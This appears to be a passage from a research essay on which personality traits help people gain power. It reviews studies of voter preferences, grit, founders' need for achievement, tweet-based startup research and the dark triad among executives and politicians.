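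Voters say they want conscientious politicians. *What personality traits do citizens want politicians to have?* (Bergeron et al., 2025) reports three studies in Belgium, Canada and Israel: a survey of 4,543 people, an experiment with 1,031 and a conjoint experiment with 4,313. In the conjoint experiment, participants chose between invented candidates whose characteristics varied at random, which let the researchers measure how much each characteristic affected the choice. Voters valued conscientiousness more than extraversion, and personality affected their choices more than a candidate's gender, age or political experience did.

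American legislators stand out more for extraversion than for conscientiousness, which is surprising if voters care more about conscientiousness. One explanation is that extraverts are more willing to run. Another is that participants in a conjoint experiment are told what each candidate is like, whereas real voters have to work it out. Voters can see that a candidate is outgoing by watching her at a rally for twenty minutes, but they may not learn whether she reads her briefing papers until she has been in office for years, if ever. Voters who sincerely prefer conscientious candidates could therefore still elect extraverted ones.

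### Few studies last long enough

Hardly any of this research follows people for the decades it takes to reach high office. Beast Barracks lasts six weeks, and the special forces selection course in *The grit effect*, from which about half of the candidates withdraw, lasts 24 days. The longest follow-up at West Point ended at graduation, when a cadet becomes a junior officer with a small command. The surveys of legislators measured personality only after people had won office. Catharine Cox's much older claim that persistence helps people become eminent relied on biographies written by people who already knew their subjects had become eminent.

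This gap matters because a small advantage can compound. Suppose a career has five stages and half the people drop out or fail to advance at each one. About 3.1% will reach the top. If persistence raises someone's chance of getting through each stage from 50% to 55%, their chance of reaching the top rises to about 5%. That is a relative increase of about 60%, from an effect that researchers studying any single stage might dismiss as trivial.

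The advantage might also shrink in later stages. If people who give up easily leave in the first two stages, everyone competing in the last three will be persistent, and the winner will need some other advantage. The results from West Point fit both patterns, and four years is too short to tell them apart. Researchers could eventually do so by matching the cadets' grit scores to their later ranks. But the first cadets Duckworth tested entered the academy in the 2000s, so most of those who stayed in the army haven't yet served long enough to have had a chance of becoming generals.

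## The need for achievement and the personalities of founders

Unlike managers, who rise when their superiors promote them, founders can start without anyone thinking they look like leaders, though they soon need investors, staff and customers. McClelland believed that successful founders also had a different motive from successful managers of large organisations. He called it the need for achievement, the desire to do something better or more efficiently than before.

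People with a strong need for achievement want to improve the work itself, which may barely involve anyone else, whereas people with a strong need for power want to affect other people. A baker high in the need for achievement might spend her evenings working out how to waste less flour, while one high in the need for power would rather train apprentices who will go on baking her way. People high in the need for achievement also like to reduce their work by getting the same result in less time, so McClelland and Burnham distinguished this need from a love of hard work. It differs from grit for the same reason.

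### Why the motive should suit founders

McClelland argued in 1961 that people with a high need for achievement look for tasks that depend on their own skill and effort, carry a moderate risk and give clear feedback. *Entrepreneurial motivation* (Shane, Locke and Collins, 2003) explains that he thought entrepreneurial work had more of these features than other careers. For example, a baker who runs her own shop is responsible if a new loaf is bad, and she knows by closing time whether it sold.

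A manager in a large company has to get results through other people, and may wait months for feedback. McClelland and Burnham describe Ken Briggs (a pseudonym), a star salesman whose company promoted him to manage other salespeople. His need for achievement was above the 90th percentile and his need for power around the 15th. He set very high standards and tried to do most of the work himself. His subordinates said that he delegated little and never rewarded them, and they rated the office as badly organised.

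One case chosen to illustrate a theory isn't evidence for it. But if McClelland was right, the need for achievement that helps someone build a firm should become a handicap as the firm grows, because the founder of a company with 500 employees has much the same job as Ken Briggs. It would then help people gain a little power but make it harder for them to gain a lot.

### Founders, managers and other employees

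Collins, Hanges and Locke (2004) carried out the main meta-analysis, which covered 41 studies. *Let's Put the Person Back into Entrepreneurship Research* (Rauch and Frese, 2007) reports its results. Entrepreneurs scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than other people on the need for achievement, so about two-thirds of them scored above the average non-entrepreneur. Among entrepreneurs, the need for achievement correlated with business success at 0.26.

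Shane and his colleagues describe an earlier version of the analysis that separated the comparison groups. The correlation between the need for achievement and being a founder was 0.39 when the researchers compared founders with employees who managed nobody, but only 0.14 when they compared founders with managers. This fits poorly with McClelland's claim that the motive hinders managers. If it did, one might expect firms to promote fewer people who have it, so that managers would resemble other employees more than founders.

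Ken Briggs's need for achievement made him a very good salesman, and his company rewarded him with a managerial job that he did badly. His career suggests that the need for achievement could help people become managers without making them good at managing, and the wish to lead seems to have the same effect.

The size of the gap between founders and managers is also uncertain. Rauch and Frese describe a meta-analysis by Zhao and Seibert that split conscientiousness into achievement motivation and dependability. Entrepreneurs scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than managers on achievement motivation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28, which is twice the figure in the earlier analysis. The difference in dependability was 0.01. A questionnaire that combines the two traits will therefore understate how much founders differ from managers in achievement motivation.

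Story-based measures and questionnaires both predicted who became an entrepreneur. This is surprising because Köllner and Schultheiss found that the two kinds of measure correlate at only 0.14 for achievement. Enjoying improvement and describing oneself as an achiever appear to be nearly separate things that are both associated with founding a firm.

Studies that compare existing founders with other people can't rule out that running a business changes how people think about achievement. Hansemark (2003) avoided this problem by testing 91 Swedes and checking public business registers 11 years later. According to the *Online Appendix for Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs*, which accompanies a review by Kerr, Kerr and Xu (2017), neither a story-based test of need for achievement nor a questionnaire predicted who had started a firm. A study of 91 people would miss a true correlation of 0.21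 about half the time, so this result is only weak evidence against a link between need for achievement and starting a firm. A larger study of the same design would be more informative than a dozen more comparisons of founders with non-founders.

Personality may also matter more for wanting to found a firm than for making it succeed. In a set of Austrian studies, traits explained 20% of the variance in people's intentions to start a business and none in how well businesses did. A meta-analysis of 60 studies found a much smaller difference, with the Big Five together correlating at 0.36 with intentions and 0.31 with performance. The meta-analysis is the better guide because it covers 15,423 people, and because founders who have already started a business are a selected group in which any trait will look weaker.

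Rauch and Frese's meta-analysis suggests that the choice of traits matters. They first listed traits that fit the tasks of running a business, including the need for achievement, innovativeness, tolerance of stress and confidence in one's own abilities. These traits had an average correlation of 0.25 with success, compared with 0.03 for other traits. Hindsight may partly explain the difference, since they drew up the list after decades of published results. Still, 0.25 is close to the correlation between extraversion and leadership in business.

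### What founders tweeted before they founded

Most of this research relies on what founders wrote in questionnaires or stories for psychologists. *Founder Personality and Entrepreneurial Outcomes* (2023), by Brandon Freiberg and Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School, instead used what founders had already written in public. It covered 10,541 founder-startup pairs.

They began with 65,598 people who had taken personality tests through a Facebook app between 2007 and 2012. They trained a model on these people's posts to predict Big Five scores from language, then applied it to tweets founders had written in the two years before starting their companies. They looked up each company in Crunchbase, a large directory of startups, to see whether it had raised money, how much it raised in its first round, how many investors took part, and whether it was later sold or listed on a stock exchange.

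Low neuroticism was associated with all four outcomes. More neurotic founders raised about $90,000 less, attracted fewer investors and were 16% less likely to reach a sale or listing. The 16% is a relative difference, so if 10% of funded startups reached a sale or listing, 8.4% of those with more neurotic founders would. Openness and agreeableness were each associated with a 5% higher likelihood of raising a first round, but not with any later outcome.

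Founders' extraversion was unrelated to any of the outcomes, whereas extraversion was the trait that predicted power among the employees Anderson and colleagues followed for 14 years. Perhaps sociability helps people more in an organisation where colleagues see them every day. The model may also be poor at detecting extraversion in tweets.

Conscientious founders raised about $170,000 more in the first round, but were 15% less likely to sell the company or take it public later. Columbia Business School's explanation is that careful planning reassures investors at the start, but flexibility matters more once the company has to grow.

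The result may also come from how investors choose founders. Freiberg and Matz looked at sales and listings only among companies that had raised money. If organised founders impress investors, they will sometimes get money for a fairly weak business idea, while disorganised founders will get it only for a very good one. Among funded companies, conscientious founders would then have worse ideas on average, and a smaller share of them would reach a sale or listing even if conscientiousness did no harm.

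Conscientious founders may also prefer to keep their companies. Ciavarella and colleagues (2004) studied 111 American graduates who had started businesses and found that the more conscientious ones were more likely to keep their businesses going for at least eight years. A firm that its founder runs for 20 years counts as a success in that study, but as a company without an exit in Freiberg and Matz's.

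### What "82.5 per cent accuracy" means

McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*, used tweets and Crunchbase data on a larger scale, covering 21,187 startups. UNSW's *Founder personality could predict start-up success* (2023), a university press release, announced that their algorithm "could distinguish successful start-up founders with 82.5 per cent accuracy". The algorithm cannot tell which startups will succeed, although the quotation is easy to read that way, and McCarthy and colleagues did not test it on that question.

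They gave the algorithm two groups of Twitter users: about 4,400 founders whose companies had raised more than $100,000, and 6,685 employees in the 112 occupations where founders are rarest. An earlier version of the paper, *The Science of Startups* (2023), lists cashiers, palaeontologists and furniture removers among these occupations. The algorithm correctly identified 77% of the founders and 88% of the employees, an average of 82.5%.

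The figure shows that funded founders sound different on Twitter from people in very unentrepreneurial jobs, but not that they sound different from founders who failed or from the managers and technology chiefs who might have become founders. The comparison excluded jobs that founders often hold, which makes founders easier to identify.

The figure would also mislead anyone who used the algorithm to look for founders. Suppose 1% of Twitter users have founded a company that raised this much. Among 10,000 users, the algorithm would pick out 77 of the 100 founders and 1,188 of the 9,900 other people. Only about 6% of the people it picked would be founders.

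An accuracy of 82.5% would not be impressive for predicting success, because guessing "unsuccessful" every time would be right 84% of the time. McCarthy and colleagues counted a startup as successful if another company bought it, if it bought another company, or if it listed on a stock exchange. Only 3,442 of the 21,187 startups met this definition.

McCarthy and colleagues studied success separately. Companies with three or more founders were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with one, and some combinations of personalities did better than others. They also reported that the highest scores within a team for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness tended to be higher in successful teams. But successful teams also tended to be larger, and a larger team is likely to have a higher top score by chance. If founders were drawn at random, the highest scorer among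 three would on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on any trait, while a lone founder would on average be at the mean. The comparison of specific combinations is more convincing because it allowed for other features of the company.

### Missing failures and public posts

Both studies depend on Crunchbase, which is more likely to include companies that succeed. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that companies that fail early are less likely to appear and that failed companies may delete their profiles.

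How much this matters depends on which failures are missing. For example, calm and anxious founders might each start 1,000 companies, with 100 successes among the calm founders and 50 among the anxious ones. If the directory is missing 300 of the calm founders' failures and 600 of the anxious founders' failures, the success rates among the listed companies are 14.3% and 12.5%, and the calm founders' twofold advantage almost vanishes. If the same share of failures is missing from both groups, the advantage stays close to twofold. The directory alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

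The tweets cause a different problem, because people who already have a company use Twitter to promote it. McCarthy and colleagues found that founders differed from employees most in adventurousness, low modesty and activity level, and someone who announces a new product every week will seem to have all three traits, whatever their actual personality. They argued that personality is stable in adulthood, so it must affect success and not the reverse. But they measured language, and they cite evidence that entrepreneurs' language on social media changes after a business fails.

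*What Matters Most?* (2025), a meta-analysis of attempts to predict startup success with AI, warns of a similar mistake, which it calls look-ahead bias. A model that predicts a company's success from its later funding rounds is using information that nobody had at the start.

Freiberg and Matz handled this problem much better by using only tweets from before the company existed. This only partly solves it, because some founders had run earlier companies and others were probably already looking for investors. Investors read Twitter, so a calm and well-organised feed may have helped founders raise money whether or not it reflected their character.

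A survey with different weaknesses offers a partial check on Freiberg and Matz's findings. In *What 20,000 People Taught Us About Entrepreneurship and Startups*, Greenberg and Over analysed answers from users of an online quiz, about 7,000 of whom had started a company. Anxious people reported less success, which agrees with Freiberg and Matz, but extraverts reported more, which does not. Together, all the traits and opinions measured explained only 10–14% of the variance in success and in funds raised. Feeling driven to have "enormous achievements" correlated at 0.17 with having started a company, but it added almost no predictive power once the researchers accounted for other traits, such as willingness to take risks.

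People gave these answers after the outcome was known, and those whose companies did well may remember themselves as calm. Low neuroticism is still the best-supported result, because it appears both in tweets written before the outcome and in people's descriptions of themselves.

### When founders refuse to stop

The investor Paul Graham, whose advice Greenberg and Over tested, considers determination more important than intelligence in a founder. Many successful founders fit this view, including the founder of the design company Canva, whom more than 100 investors turned down. But such examples are weak evidence, because founders who gave up after 100 refusals, or who are still trying after 300, rarely make the news.

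Baum and Locke (2004) provide better evidence. They measured the tenacity of 229 chief executives of small American architectural woodwork firms, then tracked the firms' growth over six years. Firms with more tenacious founders grew more, but tenacity affected growth only indirectly. More tenacious founders also tended to be better at finding resources, and both traits affected growth through the founder's goals, confidence and ability to communicate a vision. Persistence seems to have helped when founders used the time to find money and people.

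The economist Thomas Åstebro studied how inventors respond when experts advise them to stop, and Daniel Kahneman described the results in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. A Canadian programme rated inventions on 37 criteria, such as production cost and likely demand, and told most inventors that their idea would fail. Of 411 inventions with the lowest grade, five reached the market and none made money. Yet 47% of the inventors who received a clear prediction of failure carried on, and on average they doubled their losses before giving up. Optimistic inventors were more likely to continue.

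These inventors and Canva's founder all persisted after bad news, but the inventors' news was more informative. Investors refuse nearly everyone, including many founders who later succeed, so one more refusal is weak evidence about a company's prospects. The Canadian experts' lowest grade, by contrast, was almost never wrong. Persistence helps when a founder can distinguish strong evidence of failure from weak evidence, and a questionnaire about finishing what one starts doesn't measure that ability.

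Greenberg and Over found that seeking critical feedback was among the best predictors of success, which fits this view. A study of 159 founders and chief executives by Hmieleski and Baron (2008) also fits it. In fast-changing industries, firms with confident leaders did better if the leader was moderately optimistic and worse if the leader was very optimistic.

Persistence still matters to the question of who ends up with power, despite these losses. Most people who ignore good advice to stop will lose money, but the few founders of very large companies may nearly all have ignored some advice. Persistence can therefore be common among the most successful founders even if it loses money for the average founder.

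### Does founding a successful firm bring power?

The outcomes in these studies are a poor measure of a founder's power. A founder who owns most of a large company has power because she decides what it makes, whom it employs and where its money goes. But McCarthy and colleagues count buying another company and being bought as the same kind of success, although the first gives a founder more to control and the second often ends her control. Listing on a stock exchange brings in shareholders who may be able to remove her. Having three founders makes success more likely, but they have to share authority.

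Founders often lose control well before a sale. Noam Wasserman studied 212 American startups and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their company was three years old. Fewer than a quarter led their company when it went public.

Many founders may not want power over others. Rauch and Frese linked starting and succeeding in business to traits including the need for autonomy, the wish to set one's own goals without a supervisor. People can satisfy this need by working alone. Someone who also has a strong need for achievement wants to do a thing well and without interference, and might happily sell the company to somebody who enjoys running a large organisation.

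Freiberg and Matz's conscientious founders look more successful when judged by control instead of exits. They were less likely to sell, and they raised more money from fewer investors, so they had more to spend and fewer backers to answer to. However, each investor may have demanded a larger say in return, and tweets and Crunchbase profiles don't show how voting power was divided.

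## Narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy

Many observers see ruthless people in power and conclude that ruthlessness got them there. Psychologists have tested this idea mainly with three traits that Paulhus and Williams grouped together in 2002 as the dark triad: narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. These researchers treat them as traits that everyone has to some degree, and a high score is not a diagnosis. The three traits are more specific than disagreeableness, so one of them might still help people gain power even though disagreeableness gave no advantage in Anderson and colleagues' 14-year studies.

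### Wanting power, using people and acting on impulse

O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012) give the usual definitions in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*. Narcissism is an inflated view of oneself, with fantasies of control and success and a wish to be admired. Machiavellianism combines a belief that manipulation works, a low opinion of human nature and a readiness to put expediency before principle. Psychopathy is a lack of concern for other people and rules, with impulsiveness and little guilt.

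Only some parts of these traits have anything to do with wanting power. The table separates them, with items from the questionnaires where they fit:

| | Wanting power or admiration | Readiness to use ruthless means | Impulsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | "I like to be the center of attention" | A sense of entitlement, which makes exploiting others seem fair | Not part of the definition |
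| Machiavellianism | Not part of the definition | "It is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there" | Not part of the definition |
| Psychopathy | Not part of the definition | Callousness and superficial charm | Questioning authority "just for the hell of it" |

Machiavellians may scheme only for small advantages, such as better shifts at work. Psychopathy combines callousness and calm under pressure, which might help a career, with impulsiveness, which should ruin it. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 42 American presidents that separated these parts, which a total psychopathy score adds together. Presidents whom experts rated high on "fearless dominance" also had better ratings for persuading the public and handling crises. "Impulsive antisociality" had almost no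 such benefits and was associated with attempts at impeachment.

The three traits overlap. After correcting for measurement error, O'Boyle and colleagues found correlations of 0.30 between narcissism and Machiavellianism, 0.51 between narcissism and psychopathy, and 0.59 between Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

Some researchers prefer to measure a single trait, honesty-humility, whose low end overlaps with much of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. It is the sixth trait in a model called HEXACO, which otherwise resembles the Big Five. *Too honest and humble to run for office?* (van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues, 2025) lists its four parts as sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. Someone low in greed avoidance pursues power, status and money, while someone low in sincerity and fairness is willing to manipulate and exploit people to get them. Unlike psychopathy, low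 honesty-humility doesn't include impulsiveness, so it is closer to what people usually mean by ruthless ambition. *Three Nightmare Traits in Leaders* (2018) similarly treats dishonesty and carelessness as different faults in a leader, and connects dishonesty with low honesty-humility.

### Misconduct and performance at work

O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people, from studies published between 1951 and 2011. They looked at job performance and at counterproductive behaviour, such as theft, bullying and sabotage. These are the correlations, corrected for measurement error:

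| | Job performance | Counterproductive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| Psychopathy | −0.10 | 0.07 |

Together the three traits explained about 1% of the variance in performance and 28% of the variance in counterproductive behaviour. Both outcomes are relevant to promotion, though neither measures power. Employers who promoted people strictly on performance would barely favour or penalise dark traits, but they would hold back many narcissists if they also tracked misconduct.

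Surprisingly, psychopathy had the weakest link with misconduct. Many of the psychopathy samples came from police officers, soldiers and prison guards, and the link was weaker in jobs with authority. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people who reach such jobs may be the ones who can control themselves. They also suggest that the usual lists of misconduct may leave out what these people do. For example, a list that covers theft and missed shifts would not include a police officer provoking a suspect in order to use force on him.

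Narcissism's correlation with performance was more negative among people in positions of authority, though still small. Only 11 of the 146 samples with data on performance or misconduct came from managerial settings, compared with 60 from law enforcement, so these results are weak evidence about executives.

### Why narcissists come to lead

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies of leadership and analyzed leader emergence separately from effectiveness. Across 18 samples with 3,131 people, narcissism correlated with emergence at 0.16, which is between small and medium by Funder and Ozer's standards. At that correlation, someone in the top 1% on narcissism would have about a 2.7% chance of being in the top 1% on emergence.

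Extraversion accounts for all of this advantage. Narcissism correlates with extraversion at 0.55, and extraversion correlates with leadership emergence at 0.33 in Judge and colleagues' meta-analysis. In a model with both traits, the coefficient for narcissism is (0.16 − 0.55 × 0.33) / (1 − 0.55²), or −0.03. Narcissists become leaders more often than other people because they tend to be outgoing and assertive. They are no more likely to become leaders than less narcissistic people who are equally extraverted.

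Most of the emergence studies put students in leaderless discussion groups, and where a study collected ratings several times, Grijalva and colleagues used the first. This favours narcissists, whom group members in a 1998 study by Paulhus described as confident and entertaining after one meeting but hostile, arrogant and cold after several weeks. In the pooled data, narcissism's correlation with emergence was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, although the confidence intervals overlap. Narcissism may therefore help an employee waiting years for promotion less than the average correlation of 0.16 suggests. The average may be a better guide to job interviews, which last about as long as one of these discussions.

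Narcissism had almost no overall correlation with how well people led (0.03). It correlated at 0.29 with people's ratings of their own leadership, but only at 0.04 with their supervisors' ratings and 0.02 with their peers'. Studies that ask people how successful they are will therefore make narcissism look more useful than it is.

Grijalva and colleagues also found that moderately narcissistic leaders did slightly better than those at either extreme. Their six samples, totalling 1,713 working adults, came from Hogan Assessment Systems, the company that publishes the questionnaire. The curve relating narcissism to leadership bent downwards in all six samples, but the bend was statistically significant in only two. They explain the pattern by suggesting that only the milder signs of narcissism are useful in a leader. For example, many people will agree that they have a talent for influencing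 others, but only very narcissistic people say they usually show off when they get the chance.

The effect is tiny, and it concerns how well people lead rather than who becomes a leader. The average coefficient for the curve was −0.06. If scores are normally distributed, a leader who scores 2 standard deviations above or below average would be rated only about 0.17 standard deviations lower than a leader with an average score.

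### Psychopathy in men and women

*Shall we serve the dark lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 datasets on psychopathy and leadership. According to Medical News Today, people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less likely to be effective ones. Harms added that psychopathic leaders made no difference to a company's profits, but that their subordinates would still hate them.

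The results differed between men and women. In a summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers wrote that selection was failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies. Women were penalised for behaving in stereotypically male ways. People may see bold and unfeeling behaviour as leader-like in a man and offensive in a woman. If so, the weak average combines a small advantage for men with a disadvantage for women.

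The alarming figures in popular books about psychopaths in business are compatible with a weak correlation between psychopathy and rank. O'Boyle and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.5% of top executives score very high on tests of psychopathy. If 1% of the whole population would score as high, a correlation of about 0.2 would be enough to produce 3.5% among the top 1% of executives.

### Honesty-humility and the decision to run

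Dark traits could matter at several stages of a political career, beginning with the ambition to run. Peterson and Palmer linked all three traits to that ambition. Van de Wardt and colleagues note that most such research took place in the United States and Canada, often with students. North American elections are contests between individuals, which might attract self-promoters more than systems where people vote for a party list do.

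They therefore surveyed 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland in 2022. Each person answered four questions on each HEXACO trait, including honesty-humility. The table gives the estimated chances for people with the lowest and highest possible honesty-humility, after allowing for the other traits and for differences such as age, education and interest in politics. The last column compares people at the 75th percentile with those at the 25th.

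| | Lowest honesty-humility | Highest honesty-humility | 75th percentile compared with 25th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had considered running | 38% | 13% | 6 points lower |
| Felt at least somewhat qualified | 65% | 29% | 9 points lower |
| Had been asked to run | 14% | 6% | 2 points lower |
| Had run | 21% | 2% | 3 points lower |

The middle columns show large differences, but they compare kinds of people who are very uncommon. The average score was 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and few people described themselves as thoroughly dishonest and greedy. The last column is a better guide to ordinary differences between people, which still matter for something as rare as standing for office. The pattern for considering a run and for running held in all five countries. Van de Wardt and colleagues also checked whether very honest people were drawn to politics too, perhaps by a sense of duty, and found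 no sign of it.

Parties don't seem to correct for this by approaching honest people, even though voters say they prefer them. But the survey can't separate a party's preferences from the behaviour of the people it approaches. Recruiters may like some ruthlessness, or they may fail to notice it. Immodest people may also make sure that the local party chairman knows who they are.

The figures for running for office may be unreliable. In the survey, 773 people, about 7% of the sample, said they had been candidates. That is high for the general public, since Fox and Lawless found about the same share among well-placed Americans. Long party lists in local elections may explain some of this, but people who admit to being insincere may also be more likely to claim a candidacy that never happened.

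Careless answers would create a similar problem. People who click at random tend to score near the middle of the personality scale, which is below the average for honesty-humility, and have a good chance of ticking "yes" to having run. The average for extraversion was also well above the midpoint, so this might help explain why extraverts were, surprisingly, less likely than others to say they had run. Careless answers can't fully explain the honesty-humility result, because the chance of having run rose most steeply among people with very low scores, well below what random clicking would produce. The result on considering a run is safer, because many more people have considered one and because it agrees with the earlier North American studies.

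Political ambition also isn't confined to people with dark traits. Van de Wardt and colleagues cite American research in which people high in empathy and people high in narcissism were both more likely to run for office.

### Do dark traits win votes?

There is only weak evidence that dark traits help candidates once they are on the ballot. In *The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons*, Nai (2019) examined 122 leading candidates in 55 national elections held between June 2016 and March 2018. An average of about six political scientists rated each candidate's personality from 0 to 4, using two statements per trait. Nai then compared the ratings with the candidates' vote shares, controlling for factors including incumbency, ideology and campaign style.

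Each extra point on psychopathy was associated with a vote share about 6 percentage points higher. Narcissism and Machiavellianism made no clear difference overall. An extra point on conscientiousness was associated with a vote share about 7 percentage points higher, so candidates with a reputation for being dependable did at least as well as those with a reputation for being callous.

The result for psychopathy missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it weakened when Nai measured success in other ways or controlled for a country's region and economy. It is also hard to interpret because candidates whom experts rated high on psychopathy usually scored high on Machiavellianism (a correlation of 0.74) and low on agreeableness (−0.67). The model estimates how success changes when psychopathy rises and those two traits stay the same, but few real candidates show that combination.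 Experts also tended to rate the same candidates as psychopathic and emotionally unstable. Nai concluded that his measure captured impulsiveness and boldness more than calmness, so it probably did not capture the fearless dominance associated with success among American presidents.

Nai's analysis could understate the effect because it holds candidates' use of fear constant. Candidates who appealed more to fear won more votes, and Smith and colleagues report that candidates with darker ratings in the same dataset relied more on fear and personal attacks. The estimate therefore excludes any votes that callous candidates won by frightening people.

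Narcissism seemed to help right-wing candidates, but this finding needs confirming on new elections. Nai tested whether the effect of each of eight traits depended on any of five characteristics of the candidate, such as age or ideology. Four of these 40 tests were significant, including the one for narcissism and ideology, but about two would be significant by chance alone.

It seems unlikely that voters reward dark traits because they like them. Smith and colleagues describe a study of 1,064 Americans in which people who saw darker traits in Donald Trump or Joe Biden liked him less, even after the researchers allowed for party loyalty. Voters with strongly populist attitudes, however, were more likely to be attracted to dark candidates. People may also see dark traits in a politician because they already dislike him.

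Experts' ratings of past presidents link grandiose narcissism, the self-confident and attention-seeking kind, with winning the popular vote and greatness, but also with unethical conduct and impeachment attempts. In a separate study of 19 presidents, the three rated most narcissistic, Theodore Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, started about half of the international disputes it counted. Yet Roosevelt's inaugural address had the third-lowest score for power imagery in Winter's later count. Narcissism and the need for power are different traits, so a man could be high in one and low in the other. Roosevelt's scores may also differ because the historians who rated him knew his whole career, while the coders who scored his power imagery had only one speech.

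### The personalities of strongmen

Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, used a larger version of the same expert survey, with 157 candidates in 81 elections. They picked out 14 whom observers often describe as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Narendra Modi, Benjamin Netanyahu and Donald Trump. All 14 had come to power through elections. These are the average ratings on the scale from 0 to 4:

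| | Autocrats | All other candidates | Other right-wing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

Nai and Toros put the gaps between the autocrats and all other candidates at 0.58, 0.67 and 0.51 standard deviations. Those figures match a formula that assumes equal group sizes. With 14 autocrats and 143 other candidates, the same results imply gaps of about 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations, which are very large. The gaps between autocrats and other right-wing candidates are smaller, and the one for Machiavellianism falls just short of statistical significance.

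However, the comparison is partly circular, because the experts' ratings reflect the same behavior that put the leaders on the list. Nai and Toros describe the 14 as leaders who take a bellicose approach to politics and regularly threaten their opponents. An expert who has watched a president threaten journalists will agree that he "tends to be callous or insensitive".

We also can't tell from the study whether dark traits helped these men gain power, because Nai and Toros included only autocrats who had succeeded. They left out Marine Le Pen, Geert Wilders and Alexander Gauland, who had not gained power nationally. Comparing would-be strongmen who won with those who lost would be much more informative. If both groups were equally dark, the traits would explain why someone governs as an autocrat but not why voters chose him.

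### Politicians' own answers and experts' ratings

*House of Cards or West Wing?* (Schumacher and Zettler, 2019) reports that 239 candidates for the Danish parliament rated themselves much higher on honesty-humility than ordinary citizens rated themselves. Yet in five countries, including Denmark, van de Wardt and colleagues found that people who had run for office were less honest and humble than those who hadn't.

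The obvious explanation is self-flattery. A candidate has more to lose than a member of the public by admitting to greed, even in a confidential survey, and has had more practice at sounding modest. More experienced Danish politicians rated themselves as more honest than less experienced ones did, perhaps because of that practice or because dishonest politicians have shorter careers. Van de Wardt and colleagues suggest that most of the candidates in their survey had probably run for local office and that parties may weed out the dishonest ones before they reach parliament, in which case both studies could be right.

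Experts have no reason to flatter the politicians they rate, but their political opinions may bias their ratings. Those in Nai and Toros's survey were slightly left of centre on average, at 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and they were rating 14 right-wing autocrats. Bias can't explain all the ratings, though, because the experts also put Emmanuel Macron among the most narcissistic candidates, alongside Putin and Silvio Berlusconi. Students in Amsterdam gave Trump nearly the same profile as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.97, but both groups had probably learned about him from similar news coverage.

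Ratings from a politician's own supporters are a better test. In one study that Smith and colleagues describe, people who had voted for Hillary Clinton placed Trump in the 99th percentile for narcissistic personality disorder, and his own voters placed him in the 94th. Opponents and supporters agreed far less about Machiavellianism in another study, where strong Democrats gave Trump an average of 6.5 and strong Republicans 3.8. People can observe boasting, but they have to guess whether a politician is scheming, so party loyalty can influence that judgment more.

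The two methods also give different results for right-wing politicians. Experts tended to rate right-wing candidates higher on dark traits, while right-wing politicians in Denmark described themselves as more honest than left-wing ones did. A German survey of 1,632 candidates in state elections also relied on self-reports, but its results match the experts' ratings on this point. Candidates who admitted to more dark traits tended to be younger, further right and more ideologically extreme. Politicians evidently don't all give themselves perfect marks, so their answers can be useful for comparing candidates even if they all flatter themselves somewhat.

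Neither method works well for deciding whether politicians are more narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic than the public. The experts rated only politicians, so the average candidate's narcissism score of 2.8 cannot be compared with an ordinary citizen's. Self-reports allow the comparison only if politicians and citizens flatter themselves equally, which is doubtful.

Smith and colleagues' review shows how little direct evidence exists. They found 40 studies of dark traits in real politicians published since 2002. Outsiders did some or all of the rating in 32 of them. Half of the 40 studies were about the United States, and nearly half reported findings about Trump. Politicians took part in only seven, five of which were German. Fifteen of the 40 drew on two collections of expert ratings, one of American presidents and the other the survey that Nai used. Studies that use the same ratings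 share any errors in them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Both methods probably work worst for Machiavellianism. O'Boyle and colleagues note that questionnaires measure people's willingness to manipulate others, not their skill at it, and that others are less likely to notice skilled manipulation. The only British study in the review may have run into this problem. It tested 231 local politicians and collected other people's ratings of performance for 178 of them. The more Machiavellian politicians reported more politicking but did not receive significantly worse ratings. Either their scheming did no harm or their colleagues hadn't noticed it. Nai's experts may also have missed skilled manipulators and rated them as sincere, so his finding that Machiavellian candidates won no extra votes applies only to those with a reputation for manipulation.

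## Motivation and intelligence measured in the same people

In 1926 the American psychologist Catharine Cox compared drive with intelligence by rating both in the same people. She chose 301 eminent men and women who lived between 1450 and 1850, using a ranking that James McKeen Cattell had based on the space each person got in biographical dictionaries. Intelligence tests didn't exist in their lifetimes, so Cox and her fellow raters read accounts of their early years and estimated each person's IQ from what they had done and at what age. John Stuart Mill, who began learning Greek at three, got 190. The raters also scored 100 of the better-documented people on 67 character traits, including persistence.

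Estimated IQ correlated only 0.16 with eminence after Cox allowed for the quality of the records. She concluded that people with high intelligence and the greatest persistence become more eminent than people with the highest intelligence and somewhat less persistence.

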